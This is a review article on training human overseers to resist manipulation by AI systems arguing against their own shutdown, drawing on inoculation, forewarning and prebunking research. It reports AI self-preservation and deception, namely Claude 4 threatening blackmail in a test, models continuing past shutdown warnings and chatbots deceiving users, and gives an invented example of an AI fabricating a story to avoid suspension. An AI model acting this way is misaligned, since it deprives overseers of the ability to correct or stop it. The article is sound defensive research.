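# Training human overseers to resist manipulation: what studies of phishing, inoculation, counterintelligence and AI persuasion show

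## The problem of a persuadable overseer, and how resistance is measured

Training against manipulation teaches people to notice and withstand influence that works by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Companies use it against phishing, fraudulent emails that trick employees into giving up passwords or money. Governments use it to prepare officials for approaches by foreign spies, and psychologists have built short games and videos that warn the public about misinformation. AI has added a new kind of trainee, the overseer, who has authority to approve, restrict or shut down an AI system. Many of these systems can hold a conversation, so an overseer may discuss a system's shutdown with the system itself.

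An off switch protects people only if somebody presses it. Much of what an overseer knows about a system comes from the system itself, including its account of what went wrong and its estimate of what will break if it stops. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it, and counts spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's tasks. A successful manipulator leaves the switch and the overseer's authority intact but persuades the overseer not to use them.

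Philosophers and computer scientists discuss this as the shutdown problem, the problem of designing capable agents that let people turn them off. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an influential 2015 formulation required agents to tolerate being switched off and not to try to manipulate or deceive their programmers. Thorstad's own version requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, at least in specified circumstances, and talking an overseer out of making a request is one way to prevent it.

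It is less clear than the headlines suggest that AI systems will do this. In a well-known test from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor meant to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In another experiment that Thorstad reviews, three of thirteen models kept working through a list of maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next step would trigger their shutdown. Clearer instructions removed most of this behaviour, and removed all of it in a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers on three leading models. Thorstad concludes that such results fall well short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The results also provide little evidence about persuasion, since blackmail is coercion and the maths experiment gave the models no overseer to persuade. Rogelberg's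 Fortune article *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) describes a study closer to persuasion, in which chatbots deceived users who asked them to delete another model. The case for preparing overseers is therefore mostly precautionary.

### Fair argument and manipulation

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI system to order drugs. The system has twice ordered a wrong dose, and the pharmacist in charge types that she will suspend it tonight. It might reply: "Wards 4 and 7 have no paper order forms, so tonight's insulin won't go out unless someone phones it in. The list is in the shared folder. After that, nothing else depends on me." Or it might make up an earlier pharmacist and reply: "The last pharmacist who did this lost a patient, and the inquiry named her. You've had a long week. Why not let the audit team handle this one?"

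Both replies may delay the shutdown, and both sound practical. The insulin reply makes a claim she can check in five minutes, and if the forms are there, the argument fails. The other reply relies on a false story, tiredness and fear of blame, and it would work just as well if suspending the system were clearly right.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in much the same way. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Persuasion is the broader term, covering any attempt to change a belief or decision through communication, fair or unfair.

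People who test models for shutdown resistance use a different standard. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it pleads, bargains, plays on guilt or even argues politely for its continued operation. The grading rubric in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) marks down objections such as transition risk, sunk cost and lost institutional memory when they serve to avoid a shutdown. These are sensible ways to grade a model, but they don't help the pharmacist decide, because the insulin would be missing whatever the system's motive. If she refused to hear any argument from a system about its own shutdown, she would be protected from the invented inquiry but would also miss the warning about the wards.

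### The robot that asked to stay on

The experiment closest to this case is old and did not involve a language model. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week's activities with the robot and then played a question game with it. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's scripted lines. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept strictly to the task.

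Then a voice over the loudspeakers told participants, for the first time, that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot called out "Please do not switch me off!" to 43 of them and said that it was scared, but it stayed silent for the other 42. Thirteen of the 43 who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with 1 of the other 42.

Whether the robot had earlier been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to that decision, but it did affect how long people hesitated. Among those who switched the robot off, the average wait was 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. It was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot suddenly begged. The researchers suspect that the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will,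 and three said the choice was theirs.

That last answer points to the study's main weakness as evidence about overseers. Participants had no reason to switch the robot off and lost nothing by leaving it on, so doing as it asked was hardly a mistake. Horstmann and colleagues showed that one emotional sentence can sway a sizeable minority when nothing is at stake.

In a later version of the experiment, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told participants in advance to switch Nao off at the end of the task. After the robot said it was afraid of the dark, 35 of 106 failed to do so. The study had no group with a silent robot, so the effect of the plea itself is unknown. Some participants had supervised the robot, while others had worked as its equal or independently of it. These roles made no significant difference to how many gave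 in, though supervisors who refused the robot's request did so faster, and those who complied took longer.

Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, gave participants the missing reason for a shutdown. The 519 participants read about a home robot with a defect that might endanger the household. The manufacturer wanted it reset, and the robot begged its owner not to erase their shared memories. People who readily attribute minds to animals and objects were less willing to deactivate it, and people who like analysing how systems work were more willing. Empathy predicted how uncomfortable participants expected to feel but not what they would decide. However, the robot was hypothetical, and because everyone read the plea, the study can't show how much the plea itself affected decisions. A shutdown can seem like more than a technical step even without a plea.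 In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had students turn off an industrial robot arm, and most of those who saw its motors cut out in the ordinary way described the arm as dying.

No one appears to have repeated the Horstmann experiment with a language model making the plea. The closest study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), looked at people trying to leave a chat. It examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, which offer artificial friends or partners, and found that the apps replied manipulatively to 37% of them. Some replies appealed to guilt, and others hinted at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the people who stayed did so more out of anger or curiosity than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to feel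 manipulated and to want to stop using the app. Noticing a tactic may therefore not be enough to resist it, although staying a little longer in a chat is a far smaller concession than leaving a faulty system running.

Attachment to an AI system can also influence decisions about it even when the system makes no plea. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for a time.

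### What the law asks of overseers

European law requires overseers to be trained but does not name this threat. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article prescribes a syllabus or mentions a system that argues against its own shutdown.

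Article 5, on prohibited practices, does address manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The article restricts what companies may build and use, but it does not prepare human overseers to resist manipulation.

The oversight duties are not yet binding for most of the systems they cover. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the date for the Act's main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 but left the oversight requirements unchanged. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act takes full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real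 and says that Brussels has only bought time. The high-risk list covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the duties may not apply to an engineer at an AI company who decides whether to halt a general-purpose model.

### Measuring resistance

The simplest measure is the failure rate, the share of recipients who do what a deceptive message asks. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) describes a quiz in which Llama 2, an older language model, gave players hints, some of which argued for a wrong answer. Players followed 459 of the 1,373 hints for wrong answers, a failure rate of 33%. This figure includes players who would have picked the wrong answer anyway, and it would presumably rise with more convincing hints. Failure rates from two studies are comparable only if the deceptions were about equally hard to detect.

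A relative reduction in the failure rate means little without the starting rate. If training lowers the rate from 40% to 20%, it falls by 20 percentage points, a relative reduction of 50%. A fall from 2% to 1% is also a relative reduction of 50%, but it prevents only one failure per hundred people.

Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the number of people for whom it happened divided by the number for whom it did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In the Horstmann experiment, the odds of leaving the robot on were 13 to 30 after a plea and 1 to 41 without one, which gives an odds ratio of about 18. The percentages differ by a factor of about 13, so reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" exaggerates the difference between groups when the outcome is common. The ratio is also fragile here, because it would have dropped to about 9 if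 one more person had left the robot on without a plea.

For ratings and other continuous scores, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than 58% of untrained people at d = 0.2 and 69% at d = 0.5. The robot's plea made people hesitate more, with an effect of roughly d = 0.7, but most of those who hesitated still pressed the button. Similarly, a sizeable d on a questionnaire doesn't show what people would do when faced with the button.

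Resistance is also hard to measure when the persuader mixes good arguments with bad ones. Akbulut and colleagues compared how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed after talking to a model with how much they changed after reading static information cards. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because participants may have been responding to a fair point. They also found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change.

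None of these measures shows whether a person can tell a good argument from a bad one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, was made for that. Imagine that every argument leaves the overseer with some impression of how sound it is. Sound arguments leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the overseer accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. A hit is the acceptance of a sound argument, and a false alarm is the acceptance of a manipulative one. Discrimination, written d′ and unrelated to the effect size d, is the distance between the two averages:

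d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The threshold's position is the criterion c, a measure of response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject whatever comes:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A negative c means the overseer is inclined to accept arguments, and a positive c means the overseer is suspicious of them. An overseer might accept 80% of sound arguments and 40% of manipulative ones before training, then 60% and 20% afterwards. d′ is about 1.10 both before training (0.84 − (−0.25)) and after it (0.25 − (−0.84)), but the criterion c rises from −0.29 to +0.29. The failure rate has halved because the overseer has become more suspicious, and the overseer is no better at telling sound arguments from manipulative ones. The last column of the table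 shows what real improvement could look like.

| | Before training | After: more suspicious | After: more discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts sound arguments | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Accepts manipulative arguments (failure rate) | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | −0.29 | +0.29 | 0.00 |

A study that sends only deceptive messages measures only the failure rate, and the two outcomes are identical on that row. Telling them apart requires a test that also includes sound messages and collects a fair number of judgements. The robot experiment has no d′ because each participant made only one decision and heard no good argument. Some phishing studies swap the labels and count a spotted deception as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

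In the quiz study by Wilczyński and colleagues, players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints trusted the hints more and caught fewer of the manipulative ones. This is consistent with a threshold that shifts easily towards acceptance, although they did not calculate d′. A system that is honest for months could have the same effect on its overseer without any plan to do so.

If leaving a dangerous system running is much worse than stopping a safe one, an overseer who rejects more arguments, sound and unsound alike, may be better. But how much accuracy this loses depends on how often the system is right. If nine arguments in ten are sound, the suspicious overseer in the table judges 62% of them correctly, down from 78% before training. An organisation willing to stop more safe systems in order to stop more dangerous ones can also do so more easily, with a standing rule that a system's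 objections never delay its shutdown.

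## Why warning and practice might build resistance: theory and the founding laboratory experiments

Research on resisting persuasion began during the Second World War, when the US Army hired psychologists to stop soldiers from assuming that the war would soon be over (Vinson, 1978, *Resistance to Persuasion*). Some of their messages argued only that the war would go on, while others also addressed reasons to think it would end soon. A follow-up study in 1953 found that people who had heard both sides resisted later propaganda better. Around 1960 the psychologist William McGuire developed this idea into inoculation theory, which still shapes much of the training against misinformation.

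### Inoculation theory and its first tests

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) compared an unchallenged belief to a person raised in a germ-free environment. McGuire reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, so they grow confident in their beliefs without learning to defend them.

Training therefore starts by making trainees aware of a threat, namely that someone could attack their belief, because otherwise they will see no reason to prepare. The trainer then presents a weakened attack and refutes it, which gives trainees material for a defence. Next, trainees practise counterarguing by thinking up their own answers. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, stress that this counterarguing goes beyond the refutations in the lesson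 and credit it with producing the resistance.

In the invented hospital case, a lesson might warn the pharmacist that the ordering system could argue against its own suspension. The lesson would include a weak version of the story about her disgraced predecessor and show her how to check it. If the theory is right, she would then wonder what else the system might try and be better prepared for a different story.

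To test the theory, McGuire needed beliefs that students had never had to defend, and he found them in health advice. Nearly all students agreed that people should brush their teeth after every meal and have a chest X-ray every year, and few had heard anyone say otherwise. McGuire called such beliefs cultural truisms.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961. Students received a supportive defence of some truisms, which gave reasons for the belief, and a refutational defence of others, which raised arguments against the belief and rebutted them. Two days later they read strong attacks that used the same arguments, and then marked their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Vinson reports that belief averaged 12.62 when students had read neither a defence nor an attack. After an attack, it averaged 6.64 with no defence and 7.39 with a supportive defence, which was not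 significantly higher. With a refutational defence it stayed just above 10, so that defence prevented roughly three-fifths of the drop that occurred without one.

A persuader may use arguments that the trainer did not foresee. McGuire studied this with 168 students at the University of Illinois in a single two-hour session. One refutational text defended the truism about yearly check-ups by rebutting the claims that they would swamp medical facilities and hinder specialisation. The attack developed either those claims or new ones, such as that check-ups promote hypochondria. The table gives the average beliefs when the defence came before the attack.

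| Defence | No attack | Attack using the refuted arguments | Attack using new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it covered and none against new ones. Adding supportive arguments, which did little by themselves, restored about half of the missing protection. McGuire had predicted that the combination would work, reasoning that a refutation would shake people's confidence enough to make them take the supportive arguments seriously. Several of his predictions about the best order of the messages failed. Reading the refutation after the attack worked about as well as reading it before. This suggests that a colleague who answers a system's arguments after the overseer has read them could help as much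 as a course beforehand, provided the overseer has not yet acted on them.

The figures are noisy. Some rest on as few as 24 ratings, and one rise in belief after an attack, from 11.30 to 12.16, is hard to explain. The supportive defence produced the strongest beliefs of all until they were attacked, a pattern that McGuire called the "paper tiger" effect. This matters for evaluating training, because a course that only rehearses the reasons for human oversight might likewise score well on a questionnaire at the end but do little good when an AI system starts to argue with the overseers.

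A delay between lesson and attack may help people resist arguments that the lesson did not cover. In a companion experiment that Vinson also summarises, the attack came a week after the lesson. Belief averaged 5.73 among students given no defence and 8.70 among those who had read refutations of arguments different from the ones in the attack. The second figure was not significantly lower than the average for students who had read refutations of the same arguments. McGuire's explanation was that people who feel threatened use the interval to collect arguments of their own.

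The direct evidence for that explanation is weak. Inoculated students listed slightly more counterarguments than others, and schoolteachers rated these as slightly better, but neither difference was significant. The lesson may have taught students to distrust the attacker more than to argue, since those who had read refutations rated the attack's credibility at about 45 out of 70, compared with about 54 among students without a defence.

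### What the experiments leave out

The founding experiments differ from an overseer's job in several ways. Each attack was a single written message of about 600 words, so the attacker could not respond to the student or try again. The students had no stake in the outcome and no decision to make. They also did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them, because McGuire presented the session as a test of analytical thinking and had them underline the key clause in each paragraph.

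McGuire's measure of success also does not separate good judgement from stubbornness. The attacks were propaganda written for the experiment, so he scored any loss of belief as a failure to resist. But doctors no longer recommend yearly chest X-rays for healthy people, and a student who came to that view in 1961 would have been scored as a failure.

Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, questioned whether students were as sheltered from counterarguments as the theory assumes. In a pilot study, undergraduates wrote roughly as many arguments against truisms as against more disputed statements. An overseer is even less sheltered, having probably heard plenty of good reasons for keeping a useful system running.

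### Replication and pooled results

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. It used one old truism, about the benefits of antibiotics, and one new one, about the importance of investing in education. Each student received either one kind of defence for both truisms or no defence. The attack came two to seven days later and lowered belief by 2.22 points in students without a defence, by 2.40 after a supportive defence and by 1.40 after inoculation.

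This supports McGuire, with some qualifications. For antibiotics alone, inoculation was not significantly better than no defence. Inoculated students also started with slightly lower belief than those without a defence, so the gap between the two groups after the attack was only 0.6 points. The researchers also dropped 188 people whose belief was below 10 at the end of the first session. The lesson had already taken place by then, so the results leave out anyone who stopped believing the truism because of the inoculation itself.

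The best-known summary of the field is *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010) by John Banas and Stephen Rains. Fransen and colleagues cite its pooled effects as f = 0.21 for inoculation against no treatment and f = 0.11 against a supportive message. For two groups of equal size, d is twice f, so these are about d = 0.42 and d = 0.22. The average inoculated person resisted better than about 66% of untreated people and 59% of those who had read a supportive message. The meta-analysis excludes McGuire's own experiments because the original papers reported too few statistics. Only about half of the studies included a supportive message, so much of the literature can't show that refutation itself produces the resistance.

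Zhou and Shen conclude more hopefully from the same body of work that refuting one set of arguments protects people just as well against other arguments. McGuire's two-hour experiment is a reason for caution. An overseer who takes a course in the morning and faces a new argument in the afternoon may not have had time to build that wider defence.

### Reading or writing, issues or techniques

Inoculation can be passive, where people read ready-made refutations, or active, where they produce their own. McGuire and Papageorgis found little sign that active practice works better, although it is the principle behind modern misinformation games. Foster notes that about half of the students who had to write a defence without an outline came up with one argument or none, while those with an outline mostly reworded it. Asking an untrained overseer to "think of objections" may therefore produce very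 little practice.

A lesson can also be issue-based, refuting particular claims about one topic as McGuire's did, or technique-based, explaining a method of misleading people that can be used on any topic. For example, Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, made people more sceptical of both kinds of propaganda with one short video that explained rhetorical tricks without mentioning Islam.

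The technique-based approach is attractive for overseers because nobody can list in advance every claim a system might make. Fransen and colleagues object that it relies on a different process from issue-based inoculation. It helps people recognise a trick rather than strengthening a belief they already hold, and people can recognise a trick and still be influenced by it. The companion-app users who felt manipulated but stayed in the chat are an example.

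### Warning without a lesson

A warning is much easier to give than a lesson and might build some of the same resistance. In *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo told students what position a speaker was about to take and had them write down their thoughts before the message arrived, without giving them any counterarguments. These students ended up further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither warning nor message, by about d = 0.75 in each of two experiments.

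Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments on forewarning in two meta-analyses. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people, by an average of d = 0.38. That is close to the pooled effect of inoculation, although the topics and methods differ too much for a fair comparison. However, in seven studies with a suitable comparison group, people who received both a warning and a message still moved towards the message, by d = 0.21.

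In six experiments, warnings raised resistance by an average of d = 0.92 on topics that mattered to the participants and by almost nothing on topics that mattered less. The experiments varied the stakes by, for example, telling students that a new exam would start either soon or years later. Two small experiments by one team, with effects above 2, account for much of the 0.92 average, and one of the six found that warnings worked better on the topics that mattered less. The general pattern is still good news for overseers, who should care more about a shutdown than a student cares about an everyday health topic.

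The benefit of a warning seems to depend on having time to think without distraction. The effect disappeared in three experiments that gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message. It was also absent in three others that combined a short questionnaire with a delay of five to ten minutes. Delay alone may not be the problem, since three experiments on important topics, two of which also used the questionnaire, found more resistance when the message came two to ten minutes after the warning than when it came immediately. An operator handling several alarms at once is similarly distracted, and a warning given during the emergency may come too late to help.

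Wood and Quinn's other meta-analysis covered 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message. Warned people moved *towards* the position they expected to hear (d = 0.37). The shift was larger when they expected an expert (d = 0.71), and it vanished when the experimenter cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn suspect that people shifted early so that they would not feel gullible later. This happened mainly on topics people cared little about. It could therefore affect an overseer who is working through a long run of routine approvals and thinks of the system as the expert, though it may not affect one who faces a dramatic shutdown.

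Researchers disagree about how forewarning works. Warnings that stressed the speaker's intention to persuade worked no better than warnings that gave only the topic and position. Reactance theory, which holds that people resist to protect their freedom to think as they like, would predict that stressing the intention works best. Wood and Quinn conclude instead that warnings bias people towards looking for reasons to keep their view. The strength of the message's arguments made no significant difference to the effect of a warning. There are too few studies for this to prove much, but it is what we would expect if warnings made people more suspicious without making them more discerning.

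### Knowing the tactics, and knowing that they work on you

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people draw on three kinds of knowledge when someone tries to persuade them: what they know about the topic, about the persuader, and about persuasion itself. They learn about persuasion over a lifetime of dealing with salespeople, advertisers and relatives. Once a person recognises something as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a customer who realises that a shop assistant is complimenting them to make a sale no longer takes the remark as a compliment.

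Friestad and Wright argued that people use this knowledge to pursue their own goals, which does not always mean resisting persuasion. A customer who sees through the compliment may still buy the coat because it is a good coat. Seeing through a tactic while still judging the matter on its merits is an attractive standard for overseers, since the pharmacist needs to see through the invented inquiry and still act on the missing insulin.

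Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues came closest to training this ability in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to check whether the authority in an advertisement was a genuine expert on the product or only posing as one. Afterwards, advertisements with false authorities persuaded the students less and those with genuine authorities persuaded them more. This suggests that the students had become more discerning, a change that neither McGuire's experiments nor most forewarning studies could have detected. In another experiment, the resistance extended to advertisements not used in the lesson and was still present days later, outside the laboratory.

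Many people believe that advertising works on others but not on them. To challenge this belief, a final experiment had some participants rate a deceptive advertisement, and the lesson then used their own ratings to show that it had fooled them. They resisted later deceptive advertisements better than any other group, including people who had only been told that everyone is vulnerable. McGuire's first step, the threat, apparently works better when people experience it themselves than when they are told about it. Phishing lessons that appear when an employee clicks on a fake email use the same idea. However, the students had only one simple rule to apply, and a printed advertisement can't be changed in response to a reader's questions about credentials.

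### Predictions for an overseer

None of these theories was meant for a conversation with an AI system, but each has implications for one.

| | How long protection lasts | Tactics the training did not cover | Arguments that are true but selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | It may widen for some days as people find their own arguments, then fade as memory and motivation weaken | New arguments against the same belief, given time; other beliefs only if the lesson taught a technique | Helps if people can work out what is missing |
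| Forewarning | Uncertain: the pooled studies announced messages due within 15 minutes | Any tactic, because people need not recognise it | Raises resistance, but to fair arguments too |
| Persuasion knowledge | As long as people remember the tactic and keep looking for it | Only tactics that resemble familiar ones | Helps if people ask why the persuader chose these facts |

Selective truth is the hardest case for all of them. Suppose the ordering system correctly tells the pharmacist that two wards have no paper forms, but doesn't mention that the other nine have them or that its dosing errors occurred in those nine. The message contains no false claim to refute and no fake expert to expose. To judge it, she needs to learn about the other nine wards from a source other than the system.

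## Experiments on inoculation games, texts and videos

Much of the recent research on inoculation deals with misinformation. "Prebunking" lessons use texts, videos or games to prepare people for misleading claims before they see them. Most teach people to recognize misleading techniques, because the same few appear in many false stories. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in the experiments, but researchers still disagree about whether the lessons make people more discerning or only more suspicious.

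### What participants do, and how researchers score it

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes Bad News, a browser game in which the player is a fake news creator. The player chooses which invented stories to share and tries to win followers while staying credible. The game ends if the credibility meter falls to zero. Players earn badges for using six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a similar but shorter game, covers three techniques in about five minutes and deals only with COVID-19.

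Researchers hope that people who have used a trick will recognise it when someone uses it on them. To test this, they ask players to rate headlines or tweets before and after the game, usually from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). Some items are real news. The others are false, and the researchers wrote most of them to illustrate one technique each. In the more careful experiments, a comparison group plays Tetris. The game counts as a success if its players lower their ratings of the false items more than the Tetris group does.

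*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested lessons that require less effort from people. These were five animated videos of about 90 seconds each, made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each covers one technique: emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique and gives a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The examples are funny and avoid politics so that viewers don't become defensive. The videos include McGuire's threat, weakened attack and refutation, but give viewers no practice.

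In six online experiments with 6,464 Americans, some people watched one of these videos and others watched a clip about freezer burn. Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts, each in either a manipulative version or a neutral version with similar content, chosen at random. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the post used the technique, how trustworthy it was and whether they would share it. In five of the experiments they also rated how confident they were. The main score, which the researchers call discernment, is the gap between a person's average ratings of the manipulative and the neutral posts.

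The table gives the effect of each video as d. The confidence column covers only the manipulative posts, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Confidence | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.19 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
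| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos helped viewers most with recognising tricks. They helped about half as much, or less, with deciding which posts to trust, and usually even less with deciding what to share. This is unfortunate for overseers, whose job is to make decisions. Judging a course by how confident its graduates feel can also be misleading. Viewers of the scapegoating video became more confident but not significantly better at telling which posts deserved their trust.

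A repeat of the emotional language experiment a year later produced somewhat larger effects (d = 0.67 for recognition and 0.44 for trust). Roozenbeek and colleagues found no consistent differences in how much the videos helped people by age, education, politics or analytical ability. So there is no sign that the videos only work on people who reason poorly, which matters because most overseers will be educated professionals.

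### The YouTube experiment

Two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, also ran as advertisements before other YouTube videos. About 967,000 American users watched one of them for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of these viewers saw a single question asking which technique, if any, a headline contained. A control group of similar users saw the question but not the video. In total, 22,632 people answered.

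People who had watched a video answered correctly more often, by about 5% according to Roozenbeek and colleagues. Their effect size, h = 0.09, is a standardised difference between two proportions and equals no more than 4.5 percentage points. It was just below 0.10, the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. The false dichotomy video had a larger effect (h = 0.13) than the emotional language video (h = 0.05). The median delay between video and question was 18.4 hours, so the experiment measures what people remember a day later at most.

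Each view cost about five cents, and a government trying to reach millions of people might well pay that for an improvement of a few percentage points. An organisation with a dozen overseers can afford much more per person but needs a much larger effect.

Even the small gain is open to doubt. Every headline in the test contained one of the two techniques, so the experiment can't show whether viewers also started to see manipulation in innocent headlines. The questions were multiple choice, which gave an advantage to anyone who had just learned the phrase "false dichotomy", whether or not they had become harder to fool. The groups may also have differed from the start, because YouTube lets people skip advertisements and the trained group contained only people who had let theirs run for half a minute. About 4% of the trained viewers who saw a question answered it.

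### More discerning, or only more suspicious

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspected that the games were lowering people's trust in all news, true or false. Some of the original analyses could not have detected this. One paper collected ratings of real headlines but never mentioned them, and another left them out of its main analysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the raw data behind five papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!, and separated people's ability to tell true news from false (discrimination) from their general tendency to rate news as true or false (response bias).

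Ratings on a seven-point scale allow a finer analysis than a single d′. Each point can serve as the threshold for believing a headline, and each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a curve that bows further upwards the better a person tells true headlines from false ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random true headline gets a higher rating than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Someone who guesses scores 0.5, and someone who rates every true headline above every false one scores 1. A separate index measures bias from −1 to +1, where positive numbers mean a tendency to rate headlines as false.

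| Experiment | People | Real headlines in the test | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 2 of 5 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 3 of 21 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris, same 2020 experiment | 102 | 3 of 21 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 1,771 | 3 of 6 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

In all three groups that played an inoculation game, people became more inclined to call news false, but their ability to tell real news from false hardly changed. The 2019 players improved a little, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute to the choice of headlines. One of the two real items was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players already gave the real items an average of 6.1 out of 7, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt those items. The false items were less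 clear-cut, such as an invented report that a pay dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. If players simply became more suspicious, their ratings would fall mainly for the uncertain headlines, and they would seem better at telling real news from false. The 2020 experiment used real headlines that were just as obscure as the false ones, including one about the Super Bowl's poor television ratings, and the improvement was not significant.

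Across the pooled experiments, discrimination rose by d = 0.17 among people who played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, but the difference was not significant. Bias rose by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in the comparison groups, a significant difference.

The original researchers took the same data as a sign of better judgement, because ratings of false headlines fell by more than ratings of true ones. Higham and colleagues have since shown that such comparisons of average ratings can mislead. Suppose a reader believes 95% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, and then becomes more suspicious but no more discerning. If the reader's threshold for belief rises by 0.5 on the z scale, the figures drop to 87% and 31%. Belief in false headlines has fallen by 19 points and belief in true ones by only 8, yet d′ is 1.64 both before and after. Belief in true headlines falls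 less because most of them were well above the threshold to begin with. The video experiments also score people by gaps between average ratings, so some of the gains in the first table could come from greater suspicion.

A weakness of the reanalysis is that each person in the 2020 experiment rated only three real headlines, which gives a very rough measure of how well anyone can tell real headlines from fake ones. The pooled difference of 0.08 between the games and the comparison groups has a margin of error of about 0.3. The data are therefore good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but they can't rule out that people also became modestly more discerning.

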